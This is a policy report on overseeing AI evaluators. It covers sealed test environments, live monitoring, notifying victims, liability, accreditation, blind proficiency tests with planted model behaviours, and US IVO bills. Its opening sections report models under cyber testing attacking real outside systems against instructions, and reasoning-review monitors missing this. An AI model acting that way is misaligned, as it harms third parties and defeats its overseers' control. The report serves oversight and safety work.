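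Anthropic also wants prompts to say "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". This is sensible because a model can discover that the second statement is false and may then decide that the internet is part of the exercise. But the test environment still needs to be sealed, because a model may disobey the instruction. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) replayed AISI's incident in a simulation. The researchers made 16 edits to the model's summary of its work so far, indicating that the software maintainer was a real person outside the test, and Mythos 5 still attacked every time. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 attempts.

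A sealed test may be less realistic. Irregular argues that some tests need controlled internet access because real attackers use the internet. If an agent only needs to download tools, a short list of permitted sites should be enough. For broader access, the evaluator should have to show why the extra realism justifies the danger to outsiders. AISI now requires a specific justification for internet access in its cyber tests, and Anthropic will consider exceptions if it and the evaluator can reliably detect and halt a run that goes out of scope.

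Whoever is running a test should be responsible for stopping it, because they can watch it live. The unsanctioned behaviour began on 25 July, but the alert came three days later, from general security monitoring rather than a system designed to watch the test. AISI ended all the runs within an hour of the alert.

Such a system is hard to build. Irregular says that its incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, often after hundreds of steps, and that the records of a hacking test are full of legitimate attacks. A monitor has to distinguish allowed targets from forbidden ones, and it shouldn't rely too much on the model's explanation of its actions. Anthropic found that monitors that review a model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning led them to conclude that nothing real was at stake. Anthropic's new live monitors,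 which can block actions, reliably caught the behaviour.

If the model runs on the developer's servers, the developer should have a second way to stop the test, since it can cut off access. The developer, the builder and the institute should each be able to halt a run without the others' permission, because a delay could let a model break into another company, while a mistaken halt might waste a few days of work.

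The organisation that discovers an incident should have the first responsibility for telling the victims. It shouldn't wait for a full investigation, because a company whose passwords have leaked needs to change them at once. Anthropic told its first victims three days after finding the incidents, with a weekend in between. That was fairly quick, but some of the intrusions were already months old.

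Other users of the same environment also need a warning. It was reasonable for Irregular to wait for its customers to publish before releasing its own public account, but waiting would be dangerous if it delayed private warnings. Contracts should let any party warn victims and other users immediately, even if everything else is confidential. This is especially important for evaluators and institutes, because the EU's AI Act and the American state laws place incident-reporting duties on developers.

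The organisations also need to agree in advance on how to share evidence, and Irregular recommends doing this for transcripts. After AISI's incident, AISI and Anthropic arranged for a few researchers on each side to read the full transcripts, while a larger group read redacted ones. The two organisations published separate analyses on 23 October.

### Who pays for the damage

A contract between a developer and an evaluator can settle which of them pays for an accident, but it can't normally stop an outside company that was hacked during a test from suing either of them. A government institute may also be open to such a lawsuit, although the rules on suing government bodies vary between countries.

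Criminal charges seem unlikely after an accident. British and American laws on computer misuse mainly target people who knowingly or intentionally get into systems without permission, and an evaluator that thought its test was sealed had no such intention. A negligence claim is more plausible, and would depend partly on whether the evaluator took reasonable care and could have foreseen the harm. In July AISI could say it hadn't anticipated behaviour this severe, but an evaluator that leaves a connection open now will find it much harder to make that argument.

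Making evaluators pay for all the harm their tests cause would encourage them to be careful, but one large claim could bankrupt a small non-profit. Evaluators might stop running cyber tests, or leave them to big consultancies that can afford insurance. If developers paid for all the harm instead, small evaluators would be protected but would have less reason to check their own test environments. Developers would also want more control over tests they were liable for, which could make evaluators less independent.

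It would be better to divide the cost according to who controlled what. An evaluator that built a leaky environment would pay up to a limit it could insure, and the developer would cover the rest. The limit shouldn't apply to an evaluator that ignored an alarm or skipped an agreed check. Victims shouldn't have to work out which company made the mistake before being paid, so they could claim from the developer, which would then recover the evaluator's share.

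Legal protection for good-faith testing usually covers disputes between researchers and developers, rather than harm to others. Researchers who probe a model without permission may break the developer's terms of use, and a "safe harbour" is the developer's promise not to sue or ban them for it. This encourages independent testing, but a developer can't waive the rights of a company that the model attacks. If governments extended the protection to accidents, they should limit it to evaluators that sealed their tests, monitored them live and warned victims promptly. Victims would still need compensation from someone else.

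National institutes could carry some of the liability for a few years, at least for tests that they commission. This would keep small evaluators in business while insurers learn how often accidents happen and how much they cost. But this temporary arrangement could become permanent. The US Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which limited the nuclear industry's liability and initially had the government cover part of the damage, was supposed to last ten years, but Congress has kept renewing it. An end date for the institutes' support would be more credible if their share of the liability fell each year.

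An institute that pays for accidents has a reason to play them down. If it also supervised the evaluators, a finding that one of them was careless could cost the institute money or embarrass it. Someone else should therefore decide what went wrong and how much each party owes.

### Checking safe conduct

Checks on evaluators should cover safe conduct as well as technical skill, because an evaluator can be excellent at measuring a model's hacking ability and still run the test dangerously. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Securing AI testing environments*, from November 2026, offers some practical criteria. It advises organisations to work out in advance how an agent might misuse its tools, use credentials that they can quickly revoke, and practise emergency shutdowns. It also warns against relying only on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards.

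A supervising body could test some of this directly. For example, it could plant a harmless out-of-scope target in a sealed exercise and measure how long the evaluator takes to notice and stop an agent that goes after it. Timing should start when the agent first goes out of bounds. If it started with the alarm, AISI's response time in July would be recorded as one hour instead of about three days.

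Institutes need the same checks. AISI says it has tightened its internet controls, introduced live monitoring and reassessed how it designs its tests. It disclosed its mistakes in detail within a week. But AISI wrote the account of its own incident, judged how serious it was and decided when testing could resume, though Britain's National Cyber Security Centre supported the security work. If AISI had also been supervising outside evaluators, it would have been enforcing standards it had failed to meet.

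AISI has invited METR to review the incident and by November was sharing the transcripts with it. This is a good start, but an institute that can choose its reviewer and negotiate the scope could also choose not to have a review. METR is also becoming the field's usual investigator. Besides the Anthropic and AISI cases, it had already published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) on the Hugging Face attack. METR runs risky tests of its own, and in August it said that an initial scan had found no evidence of agents hacking outsiders during them (METR, 2026). Anthropic's first scan missed an incident, so METR's is only modest reassurance.

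In American aviation, the Federal Aviation Administration regulates airlines, while a separate agency, the National Transportation Safety Board, investigates accidents and can criticise the regulator. This is a useful model, but AI testing probably has too few accidents to justify its own agency. A government could instead give an existing cyber or accident investigator the right to see an institute's records after a serious incident and publish its findings, without needing the institute's invitation.

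## How to tell whether an evaluator is competent

An evaluator can be independent, have deep access and seal its test environment properly, and still be bad at measuring what a model can do. Clients often can't tell. In Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?*, Shea Brown, who runs the AI assurance firm BABL AI, says people's LinkedIn profiles "sound amazing, but have they ever really done any of this?" Large companies tend to turn to one of a handful of well-known evaluators.

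Brown would build accreditation before any other part of the field's infrastructure. He sells evaluations, and Fathom campaigns for independent verification organisations, so both would gain from a system that gave evaluators more standing. But the problem he describes is real, and it remains after an evaluation is finished, because a reassuring report from a poor evaluator can look just like one from a good evaluator.

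### Accreditation, certification, licensing and registration

People often use these four words interchangeably, but they give a client very different amounts of information.

| Form | Whom it covers | Who decides | Scope | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accreditation | An organisation that tests, inspects or certifies | An accreditation body, in many countries a single national one | Named kinds of test, inspection or certificate | Clients and regulators have grounds to trust its work within that scope |
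| Certification | A product, a management system or a person | A certification body, which may itself have accreditation | Set requirements, such as a published standard | The holder can show that it met the requirements when the body checked |
| Licensing | A person or organisation that wants to do restricted work | A public authority, or a body acting for one | The work that the law restricts | Doing the work without a licence is illegal |
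| Registration | Anyone who has to be on a list, or wants to be | Whoever keeps the list | Often just identity, contact details and declared qualifications | Officials and clients can find the evaluator, but may learn little about its skill |

Certification can build on accreditation. An accreditation body might accredit a firm to audit how companies manage AI, and the firm might then certify a developer, without anyone having tested a model. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) describes such a framework in Dubai's financial centre, where the data protection commissioner accredits the bodies that issue certificates. Bills in Nigeria and Kenya would have a regulator accredit AI auditors.

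Lawmakers don't always use these words in their usual sense, and American laws and bills add another, "designation". It is therefore safer to judge a status by what it allows its holder to do than by its name.

Evaluators should be recognized only for the kinds of testing in which they have shown competence. Otherwise, a group with a good reputation in one field could sell poor work in another. Accreditation for automated hacking tests, for example, doesn't show that an evaluator knows anything about biological viruses. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, by Kalkar and colleagues, similarly proposes that an evaluator's finding should apply to one version of a system in a stated use, and never to a developer or brand in general.

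### What the ISO standards cover

Accreditation bodies mostly work from standards that two international organisations, ISO and IEC, publish jointly. Four of these standards are relevant here, but none was written for testing frontier models.

ISO/IEC 17025 requires testing and calibration laboratories to show that they have competent staff, suitable equipment and valid methods, and that they understand the uncertainty in their results. This suits automated tests, where an evaluator runs a fixed set of tasks on a fixed model. It suits expert probing much less well, because good testers change their approach as they learn how a model responds. AI agents are also a problem. Brown says it is very difficult to devise a repeatable test for them, so an outside auditor may have to test the parts separately and then judge the whole.

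ISO/IEC 17020 is for inspection bodies, which examine a product, process or installation and decide whether it meets requirements. It allows for professional judgement, so it could suit a review of whether a developer's monitoring works as described. But an inspector needs defined requirements to check against. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation company Humane Intelligence and is one of Kalkar's co-authors, told Fathom that she has to help clients define what "good" means every time.

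ISO/IEC 17043 applies to organisations that run proficiency tests, in which they give laboratories a task and compare their answers with the right one or with each other's. The right answer is hard to know for AI, as it was for Gujarat's accuracy bonus. The organiser would have to plant something in a model, as it might add a measured amount of lead to a water sample, and see which evaluators find it.

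ISO/IEC 42006 (2025) is for bodies that audit and certify AI management systems, meaning the policies, responsibilities and procedures an organisation uses to manage AI. It is the poorest fit of the four for model evaluation, because a developer with excellent procedures can still release a dangerous model, and an auditor who is good at checking procedures may never have tested a model. The standard would be more useful for audits like the ones Illinois will require.

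All four are general standards, and none covers how to measure whether a model helps a novice in a laboratory. Accreditation for biology testing would therefore depend heavily on the accreditation body's technical assessor. If the assessor can't tell a good biology test from a bad one, an evaluator could earn accreditation just by keeping good records.

### Competent people, a good organisation and a useless test

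Suppose a team of experienced virologists works for an organisation that keeps its questions secret, logs every run and has a second person check the scores. The team asks a model 500 multiple-choice questions about viruses, the model does badly, and the team reports that the model couldn't help a beginner grow a virus.

The test doesn't support the conclusion, even though nothing is wrong with the people or the organisation's quality system. A model could do poorly on exam questions and still be good at working out why a beginner's cells keep dying. Conversely, models that did well on written biology tests gave the Active Site volunteers no advantage on the trial's main measure.

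Method validation means gathering evidence that a test measures what the evaluator says it does. For a written test of laboratory troubleshooting, the team could do the following:

- Give the test to beginners and to experienced virologists. If the experts don't do much better, the test probably isn't measuring expertise.
- Run it several times with different prompts and settings, to see whether the conclusion changes.
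- Have someone outside the team try to pass it without the relevant knowledge, for example by guessing from the wording of the answers.
- Check whether models with higher scores actually help people more in a laboratory.

The last check is the most informative and by far the most expensive. An evaluator that can't afford it should say that its test measures troubleshooting on paper, and should not make claims about real laboratories.

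NTI (2026), a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, makes a related point in a project overview for its working group on biological evaluations. Good reporting can show that two evaluators tested different systems or used different procedures, but not that their methods measure the same thing. Two similar scores might support different conclusions about a model's ability, its safeguards or the help it gives people.

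NTI also points out that evaluators don't always report settings that affect scores, such as whether the model's reasoning effort was "high" or "max". According to IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation*, scores on nominally the same evaluation commonly vary by as much as 20 percentage points. Researchers at Hugging Face noticed conflicting results for the same Llama model on MMLU, a widely used exam-style test. After a long investigation, they concluded that people had run the test with different software.

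Disagreement between two evaluators is weak evidence that either is incompetent. Two evaluators may also agree because they are using the same bad test, so agreement doesn't prove competence.

### Training evaluators and the people who assess them

Some groups are working on credentials for individual evaluators, which are easier to create than validated methods. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going pro?* (2025) examines the case for turning AI assurance into a profession. It cites earlier work suggesting that this would give consumers and regulators more confidence that assurance follows accepted standards. Courses have also started to appear, and the International Programme on AI Evaluation had a cohort of students in 2026.

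A credential could show that someone understands sampling, knows how to get the best performance out of a model and can recognise a conflict of interest. I doubt one general exam could cover biology, hacking and deception. Fathom complains that existing credentials often prove very little.

Someone also has to train the assessors, the people who will judge the evaluators. Fathom says the field's expertise is split between two communities, one that understands independence, evidence and standing behind a written opinion, and another that understands how AI systems fail. Few people are good at both, so it would make sense to pair an experienced laboratory assessor with someone who has built and run model evaluations. They would also need a virologist if the application concerned viruses. In such a small field, an assessor may well be judging a former colleague or a competitor.

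Formal requirements can also shut people out. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) cites surveys of the field that found that auditors lack shared standards, tools and protections, and that the work is concentrated in well-resourced places. It also cites research showing that people from the Global South are consistently underrepresented among evaluators. Requiring an expensive course or years at a well-known organisation for recognition would make this worse without necessarily improving the tests. Asking candidates to do a practical task would be fairer and reveal more about them.

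### The Delphi study of good practice

Assessors need an agreed definition of good practice before they can check whether an evaluator follows it. A group called Evals-Consensus tried to produce one with a Delphi study, in which participants rate proposals individually, see how the others rated them, and then rate them again. This gives the most senior or talkative people less influence than they would have in a meeting.

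AI Evaluation Digest's *2026 June "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2026) reports the launch of guidance on how to construct, document, maintain, use and report evaluations. The guidance resulted from a study in which four stakeholder groups rated evaluation practices, and it also followed a public consultation. The groups agreed on 27 practices but disagreed about readiness checks. Individuals and organisations around the world signed a statement supporting the guidance.

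The candidate practices seem to have come from a literature review in an appendix to *Evaluation Cards* (2026). The reviewers cut 748 sources to 103 by looking at titles and some abstracts, then to 55 by reading the papers in full. Two people then categorised each recommendation independently, and a third resolved their disagreements.

The search relied partly on experts' suggestions. All the papers they suggested passed the first screening, compared with about 7% of those from the largest database search. Experts tend to suggest relevant papers, but the reviewers acknowledge that relying on them could favour well-known work over new or marginal ideas. The reviewers also left conflicting recommendations for the Delphi study to address.

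Because experts agreed on 27 practices, a supervising body could ask evaluators to follow them without having to defend each one, though it couldn't claim the same support for requiring readiness checks. But a Delphi study measures opinion, and experts can agree on a practice that makes reports neater without making them more accurate. To find out which practices help, someone would have to compare evaluators who follow them with evaluators who don't, on tasks with known answers.

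### What national institutes already do informally

AISI and CAISI don't accredit outside evaluators, but they influence the quality of evaluators' work in other ways.

Shared software is the most practical option. AISI's Inspect is a free, open-source tool for running evaluations, which sends tasks to a model, gives it tools, scores its answers and records what happened. By mid-2025, outsiders had contributed more than 70 tests to a public collection for it. If two evaluators both use Inspect, they are less likely to get different scores for the reason the Hugging Face researchers found, and an assessor can read both sets of records in a familiar format. But an error in a shared test can mislead everyone who uses it. AISI also released an Engineering Playbook for evaluators in July 2026.

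Institutes write guidance too. CAISI (2026) published draft best practices for automated benchmark tests. In December 2025, it hosted members of the international network in San Diego to look for common ground. AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* describes what the members agreed on, including clear objectives, transparency and repeatability. Other questions stayed open, such as whether evaluators should use a standard report template.

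The network's July guide, NAAIMES (2026), goes further and takes outside evaluators through a test step by step. According to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models*, the guide recommends that they define what the evaluation measures, track versions of their code, record the model, settings, prompts and scoring, and read detailed results to find errors.

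This is good advice, but the guide leaves out expert probing for weaknesses, tests of AI agents, building new tests and interpreting results, so an evaluator could follow it perfectly and be unable to do any of these. They are large parts of frontier safety testing, and clients need the most help judging evaluators in these areas. The network plans more guidance, particularly on agents.

Grants and contracts are another informal check. An institute reads an evaluator's proposal before paying for the work and sees the results afterwards, so repeated contracts suggest that the institute was satisfied. But outsiders rarely learn what the institute checked, and an evaluator that is turned down may not find out why. An institute's name also gives an evaluator more credibility than the contract justifies. A group that AISI hired to write hacking tasks could mention the connection when bidding for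 biology work, even though AISI had never assessed its work in biology.

### An illustrative application to test for biological risk

A formal process would have to be more specific. In the following example, the evaluator and its results are invented, and the process combines steps common in other fields.

A small evaluator applies for recognition to test whether chatbots can help people without laboratory training solve problems in growing viruses. It first has to define that scope. NTI says an evaluation procedure specifies the tasks, the evaluator's access, the resources for drawing out the model's best performance, the scoring, and the baseline for comparison. The evaluator specifies each of these and lists what it isn't applying for, such as testing specialised biological design models or running trials with volunteers.

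The next step is **document review**, in which the assessors read the method, the evidence for its validity, staff records, security plans and two past reports. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) lists six kinds of information that a report should contain, including who the auditor was, the scope, the methods and how the auditor protected the integrity of the process. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's industry ministry (ISED), gives reporting principles for every kind of evaluator, from developers to government agencies.

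*Evaluation Cards* would score a test's documentation by how many of 28 fields it fills in. As with the STREAM criteria, a high score wouldn't mean the test is good. This step takes little effort and will mainly screen out evaluators that aren't ready.

An evaluator is less able to pass a **blind proficiency test** on good paperwork alone. The organiser trains 20 copies of a model with public weights, planting one behaviour in each, and the evaluator has to find the behaviours without being told what they are. For example, one copy could give expert help with a harmless laboratory procedure only when the user claims to be a teacher. Anthropic tried something similar in 2025, when it trained a model to have a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. Three succeeded, and the team that failed was the only one without access to the model's weights and training data. The organiser should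 therefore give the evaluator the same access it would have in a real job, or the result will be a poor measure of its real work.

The organiser also mixes in some unaltered copies. Without them, an evaluator could get a perfect score by reporting a hidden behaviour in every model.

Our evaluator finds 17 of the 20 planted behaviours, or 85%, which is above the 70% the supervising body requires. But with only 20 items, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 62% to 97%, so the evaluator's true detection rate could easily be below the requirement. An evaluator with a true rate of exactly 70% would find 17 or more about 11% of the time by luck.

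To separate a true rate of 85% from the required 70%, the organiser needs more items. The usual approximation, with a two-sided 5% significance level and 80% power, is:

n = ((1.96 × √(0.70 × 0.30) + 0.84 × √(0.85 × 0.15)) ÷ (0.85 − 0.70))² ≈ 64

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power, which is the chance that an evaluator with a true rate of 85% will pass. Even with 64 items, one in five such evaluators would fail. The pass mark would have to be above 70%, at about 52 out of 64, because a score of exactly 70% can't show that an evaluator's true rate is higher than 70%.

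The formula assumes that the items are independent and equally difficult. If the organiser hid ten of the behaviours in the same way, an evaluator that missed one would probably miss them all, and the test would provide much less information than 64 independent items would. Planted behaviours may also be easier to find than ones that arise naturally in training, so a detection rate of 85% on this test may not hold in a real evaluation.

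In the **observed evaluation**, the assessors watch the team test a real model, with the developer's permission. They can see things a score doesn't show, such as whether the testers keep trying after a reassuring result, how they grade an ambiguous answer, and whether anyone checks that the environment is sealed. People usually behave better when watched, so the assessors should also check records from jobs they didn't attend.

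The assessors then **re-run a sample** of an earlier job. A second team repeats 50 of the evaluator's automated tasks with the same model and settings. *Evaluation Cards* flags a difference between two parties' scores if it exceeds 5% of the scale, but that would be too strict for a sample this small. If each attempt had an independent 60% chance of success, two properly conducted runs of 50 would differ by more than five percentage points over half the time. The assessors would do better to investigate only differences too large for chance to explain, and to read the records of individual tasks where the two teams disagree.

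People who didn't do the assessment should make the **decision**, so that the assessors aren't judging their own work. In this case, the paperwork is good, the re-run matches, and the proficiency result is promising but inconclusive. The evaluator has also shown that experts beat beginners on its test, but it has no evidence about real laboratories. A simple yes or no would leave out most of this information, so a sensible decision would be provisional recognition for one year, limited to written troubleshooting tests of chatbots, with a ban on presenting the results as measurements of real-world uplift. The supervising body would publish the scope and its reasons, and the evaluator could appeal.

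Later inspections can then supply the missing data. With another 22 planted behaviours in each of the next two years, the total would reach 64. Combining the results assumes that the evaluator's skill stays about the same, which may not be true if its staff change or models get better at hiding things. If the evaluator does noticeably worse in later rounds, the supervising body shouldn't let the first round's 17 out of 20 offset those results.

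Some events should trigger an early inspection, such as the evaluator losing its only virologist, or models improving until nearly all of them pass its test and the scores no longer distinguish between them. In the second case, the evaluator may be as competent as ever, but it needs a new method, and recognition for the old one shouldn't carry over automatically.

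## Laws and schemes for supervising evaluators

No American law yet requires anyone to give evaluators a blind test, watch them work or re-run their results. The schemes that states enacted in 2026 rely mostly on what evaluators write about themselves and on complaints from others. Two federal proposals would go further. One would involve CAISI in licensing evaluators, and the other would involve it in writing standards.

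### The state schemes

Two new California laws took their final form on 9 September. *SB 813* (GovBuddy, 2026) lets the state designate evaluators as independent verification organisations (IVOs), and *AB 1405* (CalMatters, 2026) sets up a public register of AI auditors. In Connecticut, part of *Public Act No. 26-100* (Connecticut General Assembly, 2026), better known as HB 5222, creates a pilot scheme for up to five IVOs.

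| | California IVO designation (SB 813) | California register (AB 1405) | Connecticut pilot (HB 5222) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who approves | Government Operations Agency | The same agency | Department of Consumer Protection |
| Dates | Criteria due by January 2028 | Starts by January 2029 | October 2027 to March 2031 |
| Must evaluators join? | No | Yes, if they sell or conduct the audits it covers | No |
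| Scope | Risks from AI systems and models | Audits of the controls a company needs to comply with state law | Harms that each IVO names in its application |
| Entry requirements | Expertise, independence, documented methods | A fee, contact details, a description of services and procedures | A definition of acceptable risk with measurable targets, methods, staff qualifications |
| Checks after approval | Annual report by the IVO | Investigation of complaints | Annual report by the IVO, shared data |
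| Grounds for removal | Conflicts of interest, false statements, poor records, weak cybersecurity, doubtful competence | Any violation, after notice and a chance to put it right | Misleading or ineffective verification, lost independence, harm that exposes a serious flaw in the IVO's methods |
| What a company gains | A court can consider the audit if someone sues over harm | No legal benefit | It can use the verification as evidence in some lawsuits |

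Almost anyone who fills in the form can join California's register of auditors, and the state has to publish a notice that registration isn't an endorsement. But registered auditors can't audit their own work, look for a job with the client during the audit, or assign anyone who had a relevant job there in the previous 12 months. These rules cover both gaps that Bak-Coleman found in the evaluators' own checklist. An earlier version of the bill also barred auditors from joining the client for a year after the audit. Legislators dropped that rule, so auditors can apply for a job with the client as soon as the audit ends.

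The register may not include many of the people who test frontier models, because it covers audits of internal controls, such as whether a developer has the procedures it needs to comply with SB 53. A test of how well a model can hack probably doesn't count. Accounting firms in good standing can follow their own profession's independence rules instead, and the state's accountancy board investigates complaints against them. The board has expertise in conflicts of interest but no obvious way to judge whether a test of a model's biology capabilities was done well.

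The register could also be expensive, even though the scheme relies on complaints. The agency expected an earlier version to cost $5 million to $10 million a year, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025).

Designation as an IVO should be harder to get, but how much harder depends on criteria the agency hasn't written yet. Working groups will advise on the criteria, and the law requires these groups to include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The engineers will know which proposed tests are realistic, but their employers will also get a say in who is qualified to check them. Companies don't have to hire an IVO, and those that do can choose which one and pay it market rates, as long as the fee doesn't depend on the result. The California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) lists Fathom, which campaigns for IVOs,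 as the source of the bill.

Connecticut asks applicants for the most precise information. For each risk, an IVO has to define an acceptable level, choose a way to measure it, set a target and explain where the target came from. For example, it might propose that a chatbot should reveal private data in no more than one in 10,000 test conversations. Under the act, IVOs propose these standards and the department approves or rejects them. Two IVOs could therefore apply different limits to the same product, and a company could choose the more lenient one. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, by Kalkar and colleagues, instead describes the standards as set by the state.

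Connecticut can remove an IVO if a model it verified causes the harm the IVO was supposed to prevent, but only if the harm reveals a serious flaw in the IVO's methods. The rule sensibly judges evaluators by results without punishing bad luck. It works best for common harms like privacy leaks. It would reveal very little about how well an IVO guards against catastrophes, because an IVO could do poor work for the whole pilot without a disaster exposing it.

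The department also has to evaluate the pilot by the end of 2028, only 15 months after it starts. Approving the first IVOs will take some of that time, so the department may have few finished verifications to examine.

Virginia chose to study the idea first. HB 797, enacted as the Virginia General Assembly's *An Act to direct the Joint Commission on Technology and Science* (2026), required a legislative commission to report by 1 November on whether an independent verification organization (IVO) framework would be feasible. The commission had to consider whether the risks can be measured well enough, what a framework would cost and, if it favoured a framework, whether a state agency could license IVOs. The legislature budgeted $25,000 for the work, according to its *Evaluate Framework for Independent Verification Organizations* (2026), so the study is unlikely to include new experiments on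 evaluators.

Ohio legislators introduced HB 628 in December 2025. Kalkar and colleagues report that under the bill, the state's attorney general would license independent verification organisations (IVOs), which could choose the risks they assess. Licences would be voluntary, and applicants would have to show that they were independent of the AI industry and had rigorous methods. An IVO could lose its licence if it stopped being independent or its methods became obsolete. The bill will lapse at the end of December 2026 unless legislators pass it first.

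### The two federal proposals

In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft of the Great American AI Act to get comments before introducing a bill (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act*, 2026). Some in the industry objected to its audits and data-sharing rules, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework* reports that many observers thought the draft unlikely to get out of committee.

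Seven weeks later the same two representatives introduced a bill limited to frontier AI, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). It was still in committee in September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so unless it passes the bill in the next month, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

| | Great American AI Act draft | FRONTIER Act |
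|---|---|---|
| Who licenses IVOs | CAISI | A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security |
| CAISI's other work | Evaluates AI systems, writes voluntary standards | Develops evaluation frameworks and standards |
| Who must hire an IVO | Developers with revenue above $500 million | Developers with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI development spending over three years |
| What the IVO checks | Whether the developer follows its safety framework, and whether the framework is good enough | Whether the framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards are good enough |
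| How often | Twice a year | Continuously, with a report at least every six months |
| Grounds for losing a licence | Lost independence, obsolete methods, breaking the rules | The same, plus a misleading plan, serious departures from the plan, or missing a serious failure |
| Protection from lawsuits | Yes, except for wilful misconduct | None in the sponsors' summary |

Unlike an auditor in Illinois, a federally licensed IVO would have to judge whether a developer's promises were adequate, as well as whether the developer kept them.

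### A licensing role for CAISI

According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, the draft Great American AI Act would give CAISI a permanent basis in law, authorise $100 million a year for it from 2027 to 2029 and let it pay technical experts more than the normal federal scale. CAISI would also collect fees from IVOs and large developers.

The money and salaries would help CAISI hire people who can tell a good biology test from a bad one. But CAISI would get some of its income from the evaluators it supervised, so it would lose a fee if it took away a licence, though the loss would probably be small compared with $100 million. A larger difficulty is that CAISI would test AI systems itself while licensing other organisations to assess the developers of those systems.

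CAISI would have considerable power over evaluators, because large developers could hire only licensed ones. It would have much less power over developers. It would receive the audits, but the attorney general or a state attorney general would have to go to court to obtain fines or injunctions. An IVO that found a violation could refer it directly to these attorneys general.

The FRONTIER Act would move licensing to another part of the Commerce Department. Kalkar and colleagues report that the Act would have CAISI develop evaluation frameworks and standards. If the Under Secretary based the licensing rules on those standards, CAISI would still influence which methods IVOs used, even though it couldn't grant or revoke a licence.

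### How licensing would work under the FRONTIER Act

The bill sets out a fairly complete process:

1. Within 180 days of the bill becoming law, the Under Secretary writes rules on licences, conflicts of interest and the minimum content of an assessment.
2. An evaluator applies with a plan that covers its methods, how it will keep them up to date, how it will get deficiencies corrected, its staff's qualifications and any subcontractors.
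3. The Under Secretary decides whether the evaluator is independent of the AI industry and whether every part of the plan is adequate. Panels of experts on particular risks can advise.
4. Each very large developer hires a licensed IVO and gives it access to unredacted records, systems and staff, including for models that only the company uses.
5. The IVO sends its reports to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same time, and describes any limits on its access.
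6. If the IVO finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it has 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce.

According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the Secretary could then suspend or restrict the model, including its use inside the company. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, renewable only if the Secretary again found an imminent risk. Ignoring an order could cost a developer $10 million a day. This would be a major change because state officials have no such power.

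Policy Gradients, a newsletter from the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, supports this division of work. It argues that the bill uses private specialists' expertise, capacity and competitive incentives, while the government sets the licensing criteria and steps in only when the danger is imminent. The expertise and capacity are real advantages, but competition is less certain to help, because developers would still choose their IVOs, and an IVO might compete for their business by being lenient.

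The bill requires IVOs to be independent of the AI industry, but developers would pay their fees. The Under Secretary would have to decide how much of that income an IVO could receive before it stopped being independent. The bill also requires IVOs to report their funding sources, which would disclose their reliance on developers but not reduce it.

The standard IVOs would have to apply is also a problem. The bill defines an acceptable level of risk mitigation as one where a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model has a one in 1,000 chance of causing $1 trillion in damage. Its expected loss is $1 billion, so on a simple calculation it would pass if its expected benefits were worth more. A popular model's benefits might easily exceed that, though many people wouldn't accept those odds. An IVO would also need to estimate the benefits, and skill at finding dangerous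 capabilities is little help with that.

The timetable deals with the shortage of evaluators better than Illinois's does. Very large developers wouldn't need an IVO until a year after the Under Secretary had licensed the first one able to take on a client, so they couldn't break the law just because no qualified evaluator existed. But an Under Secretary who opposed the scheme could stop the duty from ever starting by licensing nobody. If only one IVO got a licence, every very large developer would eventually have to hire it, and revoking its licence would leave them all without an assessor.

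Developers below the "very large" tier would need only an annual compliance audit, and the auditor wouldn't need a licence. A company with $4 billion in revenue over three years could therefore train a very dangerous model without a licensed IVO assessing it.

Running all this would take a capable office. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* criticizes the bill for doing little to establish one. The bill introduces the Under Secretary in its list of definitions, and the sponsors' summary mentions nothing like the $100 million a year or the special salaries in the earlier draft. Giving an office such demanding decisions without enough people to make them would be a mistake.

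The bill would also stop states from imposing new auditing and independent verification obligations on developers. The sponsors' summary lists the Illinois law as one of the bill's targets. California's two schemes might survive, because the register binds auditors, not developers, and IVO designation is voluntary.

### Inspecting an evaluator's finished work

Under the FRONTIER Act, the Under Secretary would have to revoke an IVO's licence if a model it had verified turned out to lack acceptable safeguards. The IVO could keep its licence by showing that it had reported the weakness and recommended an adequate repair, which the developer then failed to make. This gives an IVO a strong reason to look hard for problems, but also a reason to list every weakness it can imagine, and the developer might then overlook the serious ones.

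Waiting for a failure is a bad way to find weak evaluators when the failure could kill people, and the reports that IVOs send the Under Secretary won't always reveal poor tests.

Kalkar and colleagues propose regular quality reviews like those of the board that oversees American financial auditors. The supervising body would examine a random sample of assessments, the most consequential ones, and any that attracted credible complaints. It would then accept the work, accept it with corrections, or find it materially deficient. An IVO would have to redo an unsupported analysis at its own expense, and it could not take new work after serious or repeated failures.

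The random reviews are the most useful part because an evaluator couldn't predict which assessments would be reviewed. The FRONTIER Act would already allow them, since it lets the Under Secretary write any rules reasonably necessary to oversee IVOs. SB 813 lets California's agency develop its own procedures for suspending an IVO, and the agency could base them partly on random reviews.

### Britain's roadmap and schemes in Asia

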